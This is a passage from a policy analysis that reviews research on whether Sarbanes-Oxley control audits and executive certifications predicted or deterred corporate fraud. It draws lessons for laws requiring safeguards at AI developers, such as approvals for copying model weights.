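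Legislators care most about whether the mandate itself lowered fraud. Even if weak controls enable fraud, the mandate may not have reduced it, because companies could satisfy their auditors without fixing the controls that constrain executives. Testing whether the mandate worked requires comparing the companies it covered with similar companies it did not cover.

### Weak controls as a predictor

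The main evidence on whether reported control weaknesses predict fraud comes from Donelson and colleagues. Their February 2015 draft uses 14,093 auditors' opinions on controls, each covering one company for one financial year between late 2004 and the end of 2007. In 1,488 of these, the auditor reported at least one material weakness. The researchers looked for accounting frauds that came to light from 2005 to 2010. They counted a fraud if the SEC or the Justice Department brought an enforcement action alleging intentional misconduct, or if shareholders settled a class action over the accounts.

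The study covered 127 cases, and 115 of them named the chief executive or the chief financial officer. It is therefore mostly about people who can override controls. A settlement doesn't prove fraud, and 56 of the cases rested on a shareholder lawsuit alone, but the main results held without those 56 cases.

To avoid counting auditors' reactions to frauds that had just emerged, the researchers included only frauds revealed between one week and three years after the company filed the opinion. The median gap was 464 days.

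They compared companies in two ways. The first, a regression on all the opinions, adjusted for size, losses, sales growth, mergers, bankruptcy risk and other features. A company with a material weakness was 1.24 percentage points more likely than one without to have a fraud revealed within three years. The rate across the whole sample was 1.60 percent, so the difference is about 78 percent of that rate.

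The other comparison paired each company that had a weakness with one that never reported a weakness in the period but was about equally likely to have one, based on its size, finances and other features. In 1,406 such pairs, frauds later came to light at 2.49 percent of the companies with weaknesses and 0.92 percent of the others, a ratio of about 2.7. Those percentages represent only 35 and 13 observations, however, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range of about 1.4 to 5 for the ratio.

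The version Donelson and colleagues published in August 2017 reached the same conclusions as the draft. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been* (2017), a press release about the published article, frauds were 80 or 90 percent more common after a weakness report, slightly above the draft's 78 percent. The release wrongly puts the share of weakness reports that preceded a revealed fraud at about 8.5 percent, by dividing all 127 frauds by some 1,500 reports. The draft links only 36 frauds to its 1,488 reports, which is 2.4 percent.

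A weakness report is a warning sign but poor grounds for accusing a company of fraud, since in almost 98 percent of cases no fraud came to light within three years. The evidence that these reports help predict fraud is still fairly strong. The association held when the researchers controlled for other known predictors of fraud and of shareholder lawsuits, and the difference fell only to between 1.06 and 1.18 points. The main limitation is that the evidence comes from a single sample from the first years of the mandate.

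### Do weak controls create the opportunity?

Donelson and colleagues also tested several explanations for the association between weak controls and fraud. Each explanation implies a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | Pattern it implies | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| A weak control lets managers falsify the particular account it covers | Frauds occur in the areas where auditors reported weaknesses | Only 5 of 27 frauds already under way were in such an area |
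| Company-wide weaknesses let managers falsify any account | Entity-level weaknesses go with frauds already under way | They did, while process-level weaknesses alone did not |
| Careless or dishonest managers cause both the weakness and the fraud | Weaknesses also go with frauds that start later, and with deception outside the accounts | Neither association appeared |
| Reporting a weakness leads investigators to catch more fraud | Legal complaints cite the weakness, and the accounts look no more suspicious than other companies' | Only 3 of 36 complaints cited it, and the accounts did look more suspicious |

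The study's best-known result is the contrast between entity-level and process-level weaknesses. An entity-level weakness was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of a fraud in progress, and the association remained when the researchers removed the five frauds that matched a specific weakness. They also found that weaknesses in accounting for revenue, where most frauds occur, did not predict fraud, while all other weaknesses, taken together, did.

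The WorldCom fraud suggests a possible reason. Sullivan didn't much care which account his false profits came from, so better control over reserves might only have made him turn to the asset records sooner. A competent accounting department that was free to object could have made it harder to use either method.

The estimate for process-level controls was close to zero but very imprecise. It is compatible with process-level weaknesses more than doubling the odds of fraud or cutting the odds by more than half, so the result does not show that process-level controls are useless.

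The test of the bad-manager explanation is also weak. Of the 36 frauds revealed after a weakness report, only about nine began after the report, so the test could easily have missed a real association.

The researchers also checked whether weakness reports simply lead to more detection. They removed the three cases in which the complaint cited the weakness, and they adjusted for unusually high audit fees in the following year, a sign that the auditor was doing extra work. Neither step changed the result. They also used a score that other researchers had designed to flag suspicious accounts. The score depends on published figures, such as sales growth, and not on whether anyone has caught a fraud. It averaged 1.41 at companies with weaknesses and 0.60 at their matched counterparts. The difference is evidence that fraud itself was more common at the companies with weaknesses, although honest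 companies can also have unusual accounts.

The tests don't rule out that fraud causes weak controls. A finance chief who is falsifying the accounts has reason to keep the accounting department short of experts and the internal auditors away from the ledger. The weakness and the fraud would then overlap, just as they would if the weakness had come first. Better controls might still help, but only if someone could impose them against the finance chief's wishes.

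The researchers' evidence on repairs also fits poorly with the view that weak controls enable fraud. In 18 of the 35 observations in the matched sample where fraud came to light after a weakness report, the company received a clean opinion on its controls before the fraud emerged. Those frauds took longer to surface than the others. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying problem. The comparison of timing is partly circular, though, because a company has more time to receive a clean opinion when its fraud stays hidden longer.

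The study makes it plausible that weak controls give executives an opportunity to commit fraud, but it cannot establish this because weak controls were not randomly assigned to companies.

### What "entity-level" covered

The finding by Donelson and colleagues does not support relying on independent oversight in an AI law and worrying less about technical controls such as multi-party authorization, because most of the audit opinions behind it concerned a lack of competent accountants and few concerned a lack of independent overseers. The study took its definition of an entity-level weakness from the PCAOB's list of controls that address fraud and override, and the definition covers eight kinds of problem. In 748 of the 917 opinions with an entity-level weakness, the auditor reported that the company had too few accountants, or that they lacked skill or training. An inadequate internal audit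 team appeared in 33 opinions and an inadequate audit committee in 17.

When the researchers tested the eight categories separately, only two predicted fraud in progress, and only by a lenient statistical standard. One covered problems with foreign operations, subsidiaries and related parties, and the other covered ethical or compliance problems with staff. The researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because some categories were rare and several often appeared in the same opinion.

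Two other categories were weak controls over journal entries and over unusual transactions. These controls count as entity-level here, although they resemble process-level ones, because they guard against management override. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a control over who can copy a model's weights or change the permissions system. Such a control is technical and covers one system, but an executive who defeats it can avoid every other safeguard. The finding gives some reason to concentrate on such controls, whether people or software operate them.

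### Errors and intent

Most research on the mandate measures accounting quality, not fraud. The usual measure is accruals, the entries that record income or costs before or after cash changes hands. Accruals require judgment, so both incompetent and dishonest accounting tend to distort them.

This makes improvements in accruals hard to interpret. Donelson and colleagues report that Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues concluded in 2008 that companies with weak controls had poorer accruals mainly because of unintentional errors. That conclusion is compatible with the later finding on fraud. Errors are common and revealed fraud is rare, so errors can mostly determine the average quality of accruals even if weak controls also help a few dishonest executives. A study may therefore find better accruals after the mandate because clerks made fewer mistakes, even though the dishonest executives behaved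 as before.

The distinction matters even more for AI. A developer's safeguards also prevent accidents, such as an engineer copying a model to the wrong server. A law could reduce such accidents and appear successful without making it harder for the chief executive to deliberately misuse a model.

### Before and after 2002

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies of the Act, found that financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002, but that the research attributing the improvement to the Act is weak. In one of the studies reviewed, companies' use of accruals to manage their reported profits rose steadily from 1987 until 2002 and then fell significantly. Some of the fall occurred because managers relied less on adjusting accounting estimates and more on real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending on research, to reach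 the profit they wanted.

It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the Act. Congress applied it to all large public companies, leaving no similar American companies for comparison. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules at about the same time, the SEC brought more accounting cases, and investors had just seen what could happen when controls failed. The Act also made many changes at once, so even a clear improvement would not show whether audited controls, personal certification or inspections of auditors had caused it.

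Section 404 requires companies to disclose material weaknesses in their controls but does not directly require them to fix those weaknesses. It relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to pressure companies into doing so. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study of 733 companies that disclosed a material weakness in the three years to 2006. By the end of the first year, 59 percent had fixed it, but after three years 30 percent were still disclosing the same weakness. An AI law that copied this approach would let a developer operate without a required safeguard as long as it disclosed that the safeguard was missing.

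Surveys offer some evidence that the mandate reduced fraud. In a 2005 survey, a third of finance chiefs agreed that the Act had reduced fraud. In a 2013 survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, 46 percent of companies thought that the auditor's attestation had helped them prevent and detect fraud, though only a quarter of the companies approached replied. The answers in both surveys come from companies whose executives the controls are meant to constrain, so they are better evidence about controls on ordinary staff than about controls on executives.

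### Why detected fraud can rise while fraud falls

Researchers can count only detected frauds, so comparing counts from before and after the Act would not settle whether it reduced fraud. Sarbanes-Oxley was supposed to reduce the number of frauds committed, which would lower the count, and to increase the share detected, which would raise it.

Suppose executives commit 100 frauds and investigators find 20 of them. A new law deters 30 frauds and doubles the detection rate to 40 percent, so investigators find 28 of the remaining 70. Detected fraud has risen by 40 percent, although actual fraud has fallen by 30 percent. Conversely, a law that only led executives to hide their frauds better would reduce detected fraud but not actual fraud.

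Detection seems to have improved. In research that Coates and Srinivasan cite, auditors were the first to expose 6 percent of detected corporate frauds before the Act and 24 percent afterwards, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, rose sharply after the Act and then fell about as sharply. Coates and Srinivasan note that researchers mostly attribute the increase to greater vigilance. The later fall could mean that companies misreported less, or that auditors and regulators became less vigilant.

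Reports of weak controls have followed a similar pattern. According to the research firm Audit Analytics (2020), auditors found ineffective controls at 15.9 percent of companies in the first year of attestation but at only 3.5 percent for 2010. Around then, PCAOB inspectors began checking whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls, and the rate rose to 6.7 percent for 2016. Audit Analytics thinks the inspections contributed to the rise. If so, some of the earlier decline came from auditors checking less thoroughly.

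Anyone judging a law on AI safeguards would face the same difficulty. A developer that had never logged who copied its models would have no recorded violations. If a law required it to keep logs, violations would appear in the first year, and the developer might look worse than a rival that still kept no logs.

Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing companies that face similar scrutiny. They can also use signs of manipulation that don't depend on anyone being caught, as Donelson and colleagues did. Neither method shows how much fraud goes undetected. Coates and Srinivasan argue that without a reliable estimate of that amount, nobody can work out even roughly how much fraud a regulation prevents.

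### Companies on either side of $75 million

The SEC allowed American companies to delay complying with Section 404 if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. This delay provided the best opportunity to isolate the mandate's effect. Companies just above that threshold are probably much like those just below it, so if their accounts differ consistently, the mandate is a likely reason.

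Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies just above this threshold with companies just below it. In 2004, the companies above it had lower total accruals and lower discretionary accruals, the part that a company's ordinary business does not explain. Researchers treat discretionary accruals as a possible sign of manipulation. Iliev concluded that Section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively. He also found that it imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

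This is better causal evidence than any comparison of the years before and after 2002, because the same scandals and changes in enforcement affected both groups. In 2004, companies below the threshold needed neither a management assessment nor an auditor's attestation, so the study measures the combined effect of requiring both.

The study does not measure fraud. Cautious accounts are not always more accurate, and lower discretionary accruals could reflect more careful estimates by honest managers. The result also applies only to small companies near the threshold. Coates and Srinivasan stress that it cannot be extended to larger companies, which make up most of those the Act covers. They also cite evidence that some companies deliberately kept their value below $75 million to stay exempt. If those companies had more to hide, the two groups were slightly less similar than the method assumes.

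Evidence from an older mandate gives some support to Iliev's conclusion. Researchers cited by Coates and Srinivasan studied the control-reporting rules the United States introduced for banks in the early 1990s. After the rules took effect, the sums banks set aside for bad loans matched their eventual losses more closely, and banks used accounting choices less to show growing profits. This suggests that control reporting can limit managers' discretion in larger organizations too. Again, though, the researchers measured the quality of the accounts, not fraud.

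### Does the outside audit add anything?

From 2007, companies below the threshold had to publish management's own assessment of their controls, but still did not need an auditor's attestation. Comparisons of companies above and below the threshold after that date therefore come closer to isolating the effect of the outside audit. The choice between self-assessment and outside audit is also central to an AI law, since a legislature could let developers assess their own safeguards or make them pay an outsider to do the testing.

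Some evidence supports the audit. *Do Small Firms Benefit from Auditor Attestation of Internal Control Effectiveness?* compares exempt companies with slightly larger ones that needed an attestation. Abnormal revenue, the part of reported revenue that a company's circumstances do not explain, was lower at the audited companies by about 1.5 percent of total assets. The difference remained among companies whose managers had declared their controls effective, which suggests that these declarations were more reliable when an auditor had to check them.

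Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what small companies gained and lost from the exemption between 2007 and 2014. They compared the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018) and concluded that the exempt companies had saved $388 million. The losses came from companies that wrongly reported that their controls were effective. Leaving weaknesses unrepaired lowered these companies' operating performance by an estimated $719 million, and failing to disclose the weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

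Adding the two losses together would overstate the damage, because a delayed fall in the share price mainly moves the loss from shareholders who sell early to those who buy from them. The first loss alone is still nearly twice the saving in fees. The estimate depends on identifying companies that misreported their controls, which is difficult when no auditor has tested those controls. It also concerns performance and market value, and does not directly measure how many executives committed fraud.

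Other researchers found no benefit from the audit. Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors studied companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and summarized their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A few companies near the $75 million threshold did not follow the general rule, so the researchers used the threshold to predict which companies would have an attestation, rather than assuming that every company above it did. They found no evidence that attestation led to fewer restatements or lower abnormal accruals. Weaknesses that audited companies disclosed were also no better at predicting restatements than those managers disclosed without an audit.

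Management's own assessment may account for much of the benefit. Fan, Li and Raghunandan (2017), in *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, studied companies worth less than $150 million, the smaller of which were exempt from audits of their controls. After the exempt companies had to start assessing their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more than at the slightly larger companies that already had audits. This suggests that making managers assess and report on their controls has some effect even when no auditor checks the report. It does not show that self-assessment works as well as an audit, because the exempt companies may have had more room to improve.

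Auditing a company's controls might even make auditors more lenient about its accounts. *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* (Bauer, Bucaro and Estep, 2020) describes an experiment in which auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after they had reported a material weakness. The researchers had predicted this from a psychological theory that people feel freer to be lenient after doing something good. An experiment cannot show how often this happens in real audits. But an assessor of AI safeguards who had criticized a developer's poor logging might similarly be more inclined to overlook an executive's excessive access.

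One of the most recent tests uses the SEC's 2020 decision to exempt most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from attestation. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, which McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues first posted in 2019 and revised in November 2024, compares changes at the newly exempt companies with changes at companies just above the revenue limit. Material weaknesses, misstatements and abnormal accruals did not increase at the exempt companies relative to the others. The exempt companies also rarely paid for an attestation voluntarily, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies did not consider it worth the cost.

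This study seriously challenges the claim that attestation improves small companies' accounts, but it is weaker evidence about fraud by executives. Fraud is revealed so rarely that even a substantial increase might not show up among a limited number of small companies within a few years. The companies had also built their controls while auditors were still testing them, and those controls may deteriorate slowly once the testing stops. Removing the auditor also makes weaknesses and misstatements harder to detect. The companies' reluctance to buy an attestation is a poor guide to whether the audit restrains executives, because an executive planning a fraud would be glad to do without one.

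The evidence that the mandate reduced fraud is therefore much weaker than the evidence that weak controls predict it. Iliev's results suggest that Section 404 as a whole made small companies' accounts more cautious, but researchers disagree about whether the outside audit contributed anything, and none of these threshold studies measured deliberate fraud by senior managers. Large companies resemble the leading AI developers more closely, but researchers never had a suitable group to compare them with.

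Coates and Srinivasan urged policymakers to design future regulations so that researchers can measure their effects more reliably. A legislature could do this for AI safeguards by phasing in the duties and recording, before the law takes effect, how often developers breach their own rules. But there are too few leading developers for any phase-in to provide the hundreds of companies that the accounting studies relied on. Regulators would have to depend much more on testing the safeguards directly.

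## Do certifications and audits give warning before a fraud is exposed?

Even if nobody can tell how many frauds the mandate prevented, it could be useful if it helped investors identify companies to distrust while a fraud was under way. Donelson and colleagues found that companies with reported weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later, so auditors' reports on controls give investors some information. But auditors gave no warning of most frauds in the study. Of the 127 cases, no more than 36 came to light after the auditor had reported a material weakness. In the rest, the auditor had called the controls effective.

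### How often the warning came first

Revealed frauds are rare, so most research on missed warnings looks at restatements. Scholz, in *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, identified fraud in only 2 percent of the restatements announced from 2003 to 2012. Studies of restatements therefore mostly show whether auditors warn of errors. That should be easier than warning of fraud, because nobody is trying to hide an honest error.

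Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose misstatements they could link to weak controls. Every company therefore had a weakness when it published the wrong figures and should have reported it, but only 32.4 percent did so, and that share fell over time. The other companies and their auditors had stated that the controls were effective.

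The study leaves out the system's successes, the companies that reported a weakness and repaired it before anything went wrong, so its reporting rate does not apply to weaknesses in general. Some of the companies that reported nothing may also have been unaware of their weaknesses. But Rice and Weber found that incentives mattered too. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they had recently changed managers or auditors, perhaps because newcomers had no record to defend. The leading AI developers are large and need a great deal of outside capital, so this evidence suggests they would be less likely to report weaknesses.

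Scholz's figures show that an auditor's report on controls can be informative and still miss most problems. The figures cover companies whose auditors gave an opinion on controls between about 2005 and 2012, and count only serious restatements, in which a company announced that its published annual accounts were unreliable.

| Report on controls | Number of reports | Serious restatements that followed | Share |
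|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30,873 | 668 | 2.2% |
| Material weakness | 2,479 | 193 | 7.8% |

A serious restatement was about three and a half times as likely to follow a weakness report as a clean one. But clean reports were so much more common that they still preceded 78 percent of the serious restatements. The share of serious restatements preceded by a weakness report also fell, from 29 percent in 2005 to between 14 and 18 percent in each year from 2009 to 2012.

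The reports were much better at confirming problems that had already been discovered. When a company had discovered the need for a serious restatement before it reported on its controls, it reported a material weakness 67 percent of the time. For restatements involving fraud or revenue, the figure was 88 percent.

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study that COSO commissioned, found the same pattern in actual fraud cases. It covered 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1998 and 2007. Only a few were subject to Section 404 at the time, and their auditors had called the controls effective unless the company had already announced a restatement or other correction. The researchers warned that this sample was too small to support firm conclusions. The larger study by Donelson and colleagues is better evidence on whether weakness reports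 predict fraud.

A regulator could get more warnings by accepting more false alarms. Smaller companies, whose managers assess the controls without an auditor's attestation, reported weaknesses in 31 percent of their assessments, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Audits of ICFR* (2014). These reports preceded 41 percent of their serious restatements, nearly double the share at audited companies. But small companies reported weaknesses so often that this share was only 34 percent higher than Scholz would have expected by chance, compared with 184 percent higher at audited companies. An auditor may make a warning more meaningful, but the audited companies were also larger, and McCallen and colleagues found no such advantage among companies of similar size.

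### Why auditors miss weaknesses

Companies should report a material weakness even if it has not yet led to a misstatement, but in practice they often wait until it has. In a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel noted that SEC staff were surprised by how rarely managers identified a material weakness when there had been no misstatement. She had also heard that auditors found it hard to convince clients that a weakness was material when nothing had yet gone wrong. An AI developer could similarly argue that a gap in its approval system is minor because nobody has used the gap to copy a model.

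Auditors often gave a company's controls a clean opinion even in a year when it restated earlier accounts. In 2014, this happened at more than 76 percent of the 438 companies with audited controls that issued restatements. The figure is probably so much higher than Scholz's because Franzel counted minor restatements as well as serious ones. Some companies may also have fixed their controls before the end of the year, when auditors judge them. Franzel still thought the figures pointed to undisclosed weaknesses.

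Some auditors had simply not done enough work. PCAOB inspectors reported the following results for the four largest American audit firms.

| Inspection year | Audits of accounts and controls inspected | Share with deficient work on controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 236 | 16% |
| 2011 | 213 | 23% |
| 2012 | 197 | 32% |
| 2013 | 211 | 36% |

A deficiency here means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on controls, though the opinion may still have been correct. The increase also partly reflects the inspectors' decision to examine this work more closely starting in 2010. The kinds of deficiency are more worrying than the trend. In some audits, the auditors identified a risk of fraud but tested controls that did not address it. In others, they relied on a manager's review of the figures without checking whether the review was precise enough to catch a material error.

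Auditors sometimes withdrew a clean opinion on a company's controls and issued an adverse one after doing more work. They did this 33 times for 2013, and these reversals accounted for about 18 percent of that year's adverse opinions. Several came during or after a PCAOB inspection. Inspections therefore seem to produce some warnings that would not otherwise have appeared, though usually after investors have already relied on the clean opinion.

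An audit firm can also improve its inspection results without improving its audits. From 2015, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who then obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Senior staff used the lists to have the files for those audits reviewed and revised before the inspectors arrived. Someone inside KPMG reported the leak in 2017, and in 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million for this and for its auditors' cheating on training exams. The inspectors could learn little from the revised files about the quality of KPMG's ordinary work. An assessor of AI safeguards would have the same problem if a developer learned in advance which logs or systems the assessor would examine. The assessor would need to share its plans with only a few people, and a ban on moving straight from the regulator to a firm it inspects might also help.

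### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. They took their cases from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million, and read roughly 800 news articles per case. The person who became famous for exposing a fraud was not always the first to do so. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

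The company itself revealed the problem in about 30 percent of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders or individual employees exposed the other 152. Employees accounted for 17 percent of these, the largest share. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, may have exposed another 14.5 percent, but the researchers inferred that figure from unusual bets against the company before the news broke.

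Dyck and colleagues linked the rise after the scandals in the share of frauds that auditors exposed to a stricter auditing standard on fraud, adopted in October 2002. Even after the increase, auditors exposed only about a quarter of the cases. The researchers found no evidence that the Act's new whistleblower protections had any effect.

Auditors and employees both had good reasons to keep quiet. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed some other way. In most cases the client ended the relationship. Among employees who came forward under their own names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

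Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after adjusting for other features of the industries. This suggests that if an AI law relies on employees to report their leaders, lawmakers should consider rewarding those employees as well as forbidding retaliation.

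*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips were again the most common means of discovery. They exposed 43 percent of the cases, nearly three times as many as internal audit, which came second. External auditors found only 2 or 3 percent, though the comparison is a little unfair to them because they mainly look for false financial statements, and only 6 percent of the cases involved those.

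Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, and customers and suppliers supplied most of the rest. Customers and suppliers would probably be less help against an executive who misused an AI model inside the company, since they would have nothing to notice. Frauds by owners and executives went undetected for a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

### How much fraud stays hidden

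All these counts leave out frauds that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment to estimate how many there were.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large public companies in 2001. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors, who did not want to become responsible for an existing fraud. Journalists and short sellers were also looking for fraud among Andersen's clients. A study compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds, because they began before anyone expected it.

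The method rests on two assumptions. One is that fraud had been equally common in both groups. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If both hold, then:

share of frauds normally exposed = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 1 percent of the other companies and 3 percent of the former Andersen clients, they would normally be finding a third of all frauds. The paper's best estimate was 33 percent, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 percent. In an average year, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud, whether or not it was ever exposed, with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

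Two findings support the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups, despite Andersen's reputation. Andersen's clients looked no worse than the other group on any of eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000. The difference in exposed fraud also disappeared in 2004–2006, once the special attention had faded. If Andersen's clients were nevertheless more dishonest in ways that these measures missed, the estimate exaggerates the amount of hidden fraud.

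The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false, but any fraud the new auditors missed would mean that even more stays hidden than estimated. A more serious limitation is that "fraud" here includes allegations that companies settled without admitting anything. The 33 percent figure also relies heavily on restatements, which can result from mistakes. The comparison covers frauds that began before the Act, so it cannot show what share stays hidden now.

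The estimate still affects how to read the studies of missed warnings, which can count a miss only if someone eventually discovered the problem. Auditors probably approved the controls at most companies where fraud stayed hidden. If so, they missed a larger share of frauds than the published figures suggest.

### Does signing make a difference?

Congress intended certification to work earlier than any of this, by making executives think about prison before they signed. The strength of that threat depends on how often executives are punished. The SEC accused the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89 percent of the cases that Beasley and colleagues studied. Within two years of the SEC's last action in a case, prosecutors had indicted 21 percent of the chief executives and convicted 64 percent of those indicted. For chief financial officers, the figures were 17 percent and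 75 percent. An executive in either job therefore had roughly a one-in-eight chance of being convicted in that period, even after the SEC had brought a fraud case involving the company.

Civil penalties were more common. The SEC barred at least one person from serving as an officer or director in 47 percent of the cases and imposed fines in 65 percent. The median fine was $100,000, while the median fraud was about $12 million.

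Most of these frauds took place before executives had to certify anything, and the figures cover criminal charges of every kind. The figures give a rough idea of the risk a dishonest executive faced, but not of how much certification added to it. Counting prosecutions for false certification would not settle this either, because prosecutors who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually charge ordinary securities fraud as well. Certification might therefore help them in cases where it never becomes the main charge. A false certification charge can also fail, as it did against HealthSouth's Richard Scrushy, who was acquitted.

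Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu provide more direct evidence on what happens to companies that wrongly report effective controls. They studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). The companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not, according to a press release from the American Accounting Association. The pattern was weaker for SEC sanctions than for other consequences.

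The researchers think this is because managers who have disclosed a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they knew nothing about it. Congress intended the signed statement to remove the excuse of ignorance, but a clean statement seems to have supported it. Companies that reported weaknesses may also have had worse ones, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, a law on AI safeguards should probably punish an unreported gap much more severely than a reported one. Otherwise, a developer's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to look too closely for gaps.

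The ACFE's figures are slightly more encouraging. Where management certified the accounts, the median loss from fraud was $100,000 and the median duration was 12 months, compared with $148,000 and 18 months elsewhere. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of certification, because organizations that require it differ in many other ways. About 86 percent of organizations with at least 100 employees had it and 42 percent of smaller ones did, and the larger organizations were also much more likely to have hotlines and internal auditors. The figures also cover only organizations where someone committed a fraud, so they cannot show whether certification deterred executives elsewhere from committing one.

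### The deterrence that nobody sees

Defenders of the Act can reply that all this evidence concerns its failures. If a finance chief abandons a fraud because an auditor will test the controls, or because he would have to sign a false statement, no researcher will record the case. A company that finds a weakness in June and repairs it by December may never have to report it. Beasley and colleagues said they could not measure how much fraud Section 404 had prevented, and Dyck and colleagues said the same about preventive mechanisms in general.

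The reply is correct but limited. Consistent with it, serious restatements among companies with audited controls fell from 288 in 2006 to 49 in 2012, according to Scholz. But less thorough auditing could also explain the fall, and Rice and Weber's results and the PCAOB's inspections give some reason to suspect this. Until someone finds a way to distinguish the two explanations, the deterrent effect should not count for much.

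A regulator could do this by deliberately repeating the Andersen experiment. It would investigate randomly chosen companies much more thoroughly than usual, change the rules, and then investigate a new random group in the same way. If the new rules deter fraud, the thorough investigations should find less of it. If executives only learn to hide fraud better, ordinary audits would find less, but the thorough investigations would find about as much as before. The regulator could also introduce the signing and auditing duties at different times for randomly chosen companies, to separate their effects.

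Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers to study, a regulator could run repeated drills instead. With a few directors' cooperation, an assessor could send staff a fake order from the chief executive to copy a model or disable its logging without the required approvals. The assessor would record how many people complied and whether anyone reported the order. Unannounced checks have a reasonable record in finance, where the ACFE found that frauds at organizations with surprise audits cost half as much and lasted half as long, though this too is only a correlation. The drills would measure how often staff refuse an improper order, but not how many executives had considered giving one and decided against it.

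## What has the mandate cost, and how have exemptions narrowed it?

Companies pay to comply with the mandate every year, however much fraud it deters. They have objected most to the outside audit of their controls, and Congress and the SEC have responded by exempting more and more companies from it. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most of the companies that still need the audit.

### What companies pay

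The exact cost of Section 404 is unknown because auditors usually charge a single fee for examining both the accounts and the controls, and the staff and software used to document controls often serve other purposes too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) therefore studied companies that had outgrown their exemption from attestation. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost the exemption. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay their auditor for a practice attestation. Because growing companies tend to pay higher fees anyway, GAO also adjusted for revenue and found that companies paid about 19 percent more once they needed an attestation. The sample had fewer than 100 companies, and GAO cautions against generalizing from it.

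GAO's analysis of survey data from a 2013 study suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies with an attestation spent on Section 404. An exemption from attestation saves little of the rest, because exempt companies must still assess their own controls under Section 404(a).

Cunningham told Congress in June 2025 that compliance had cost larger companies an average of $7.3 million and smaller ones $1.5 million in the early years. More recent averages are lower. Cunningham's figures in the table cover compliance costs in general. GAO's figures cover only internal costs and come from a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti.

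| Size of company | Average annual cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public float below $1 billion | $1 million | Cunningham |
| Public float above $10 billion | $2 million | Cunningham |
| Revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 million to $1.3 million | GAO |
| Revenue above $10 billion | About $1.8 million | GAO |

People disagree about whether costs are still rising. Protiviti found that internal costs stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, and audit fees in GAO's sample didn't change much from 2019 to 2023. But a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both could be right, since inspectors began criticizing auditors'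 work on controls much more often after 2010, and some of the extra hours may be what a proper audit takes.

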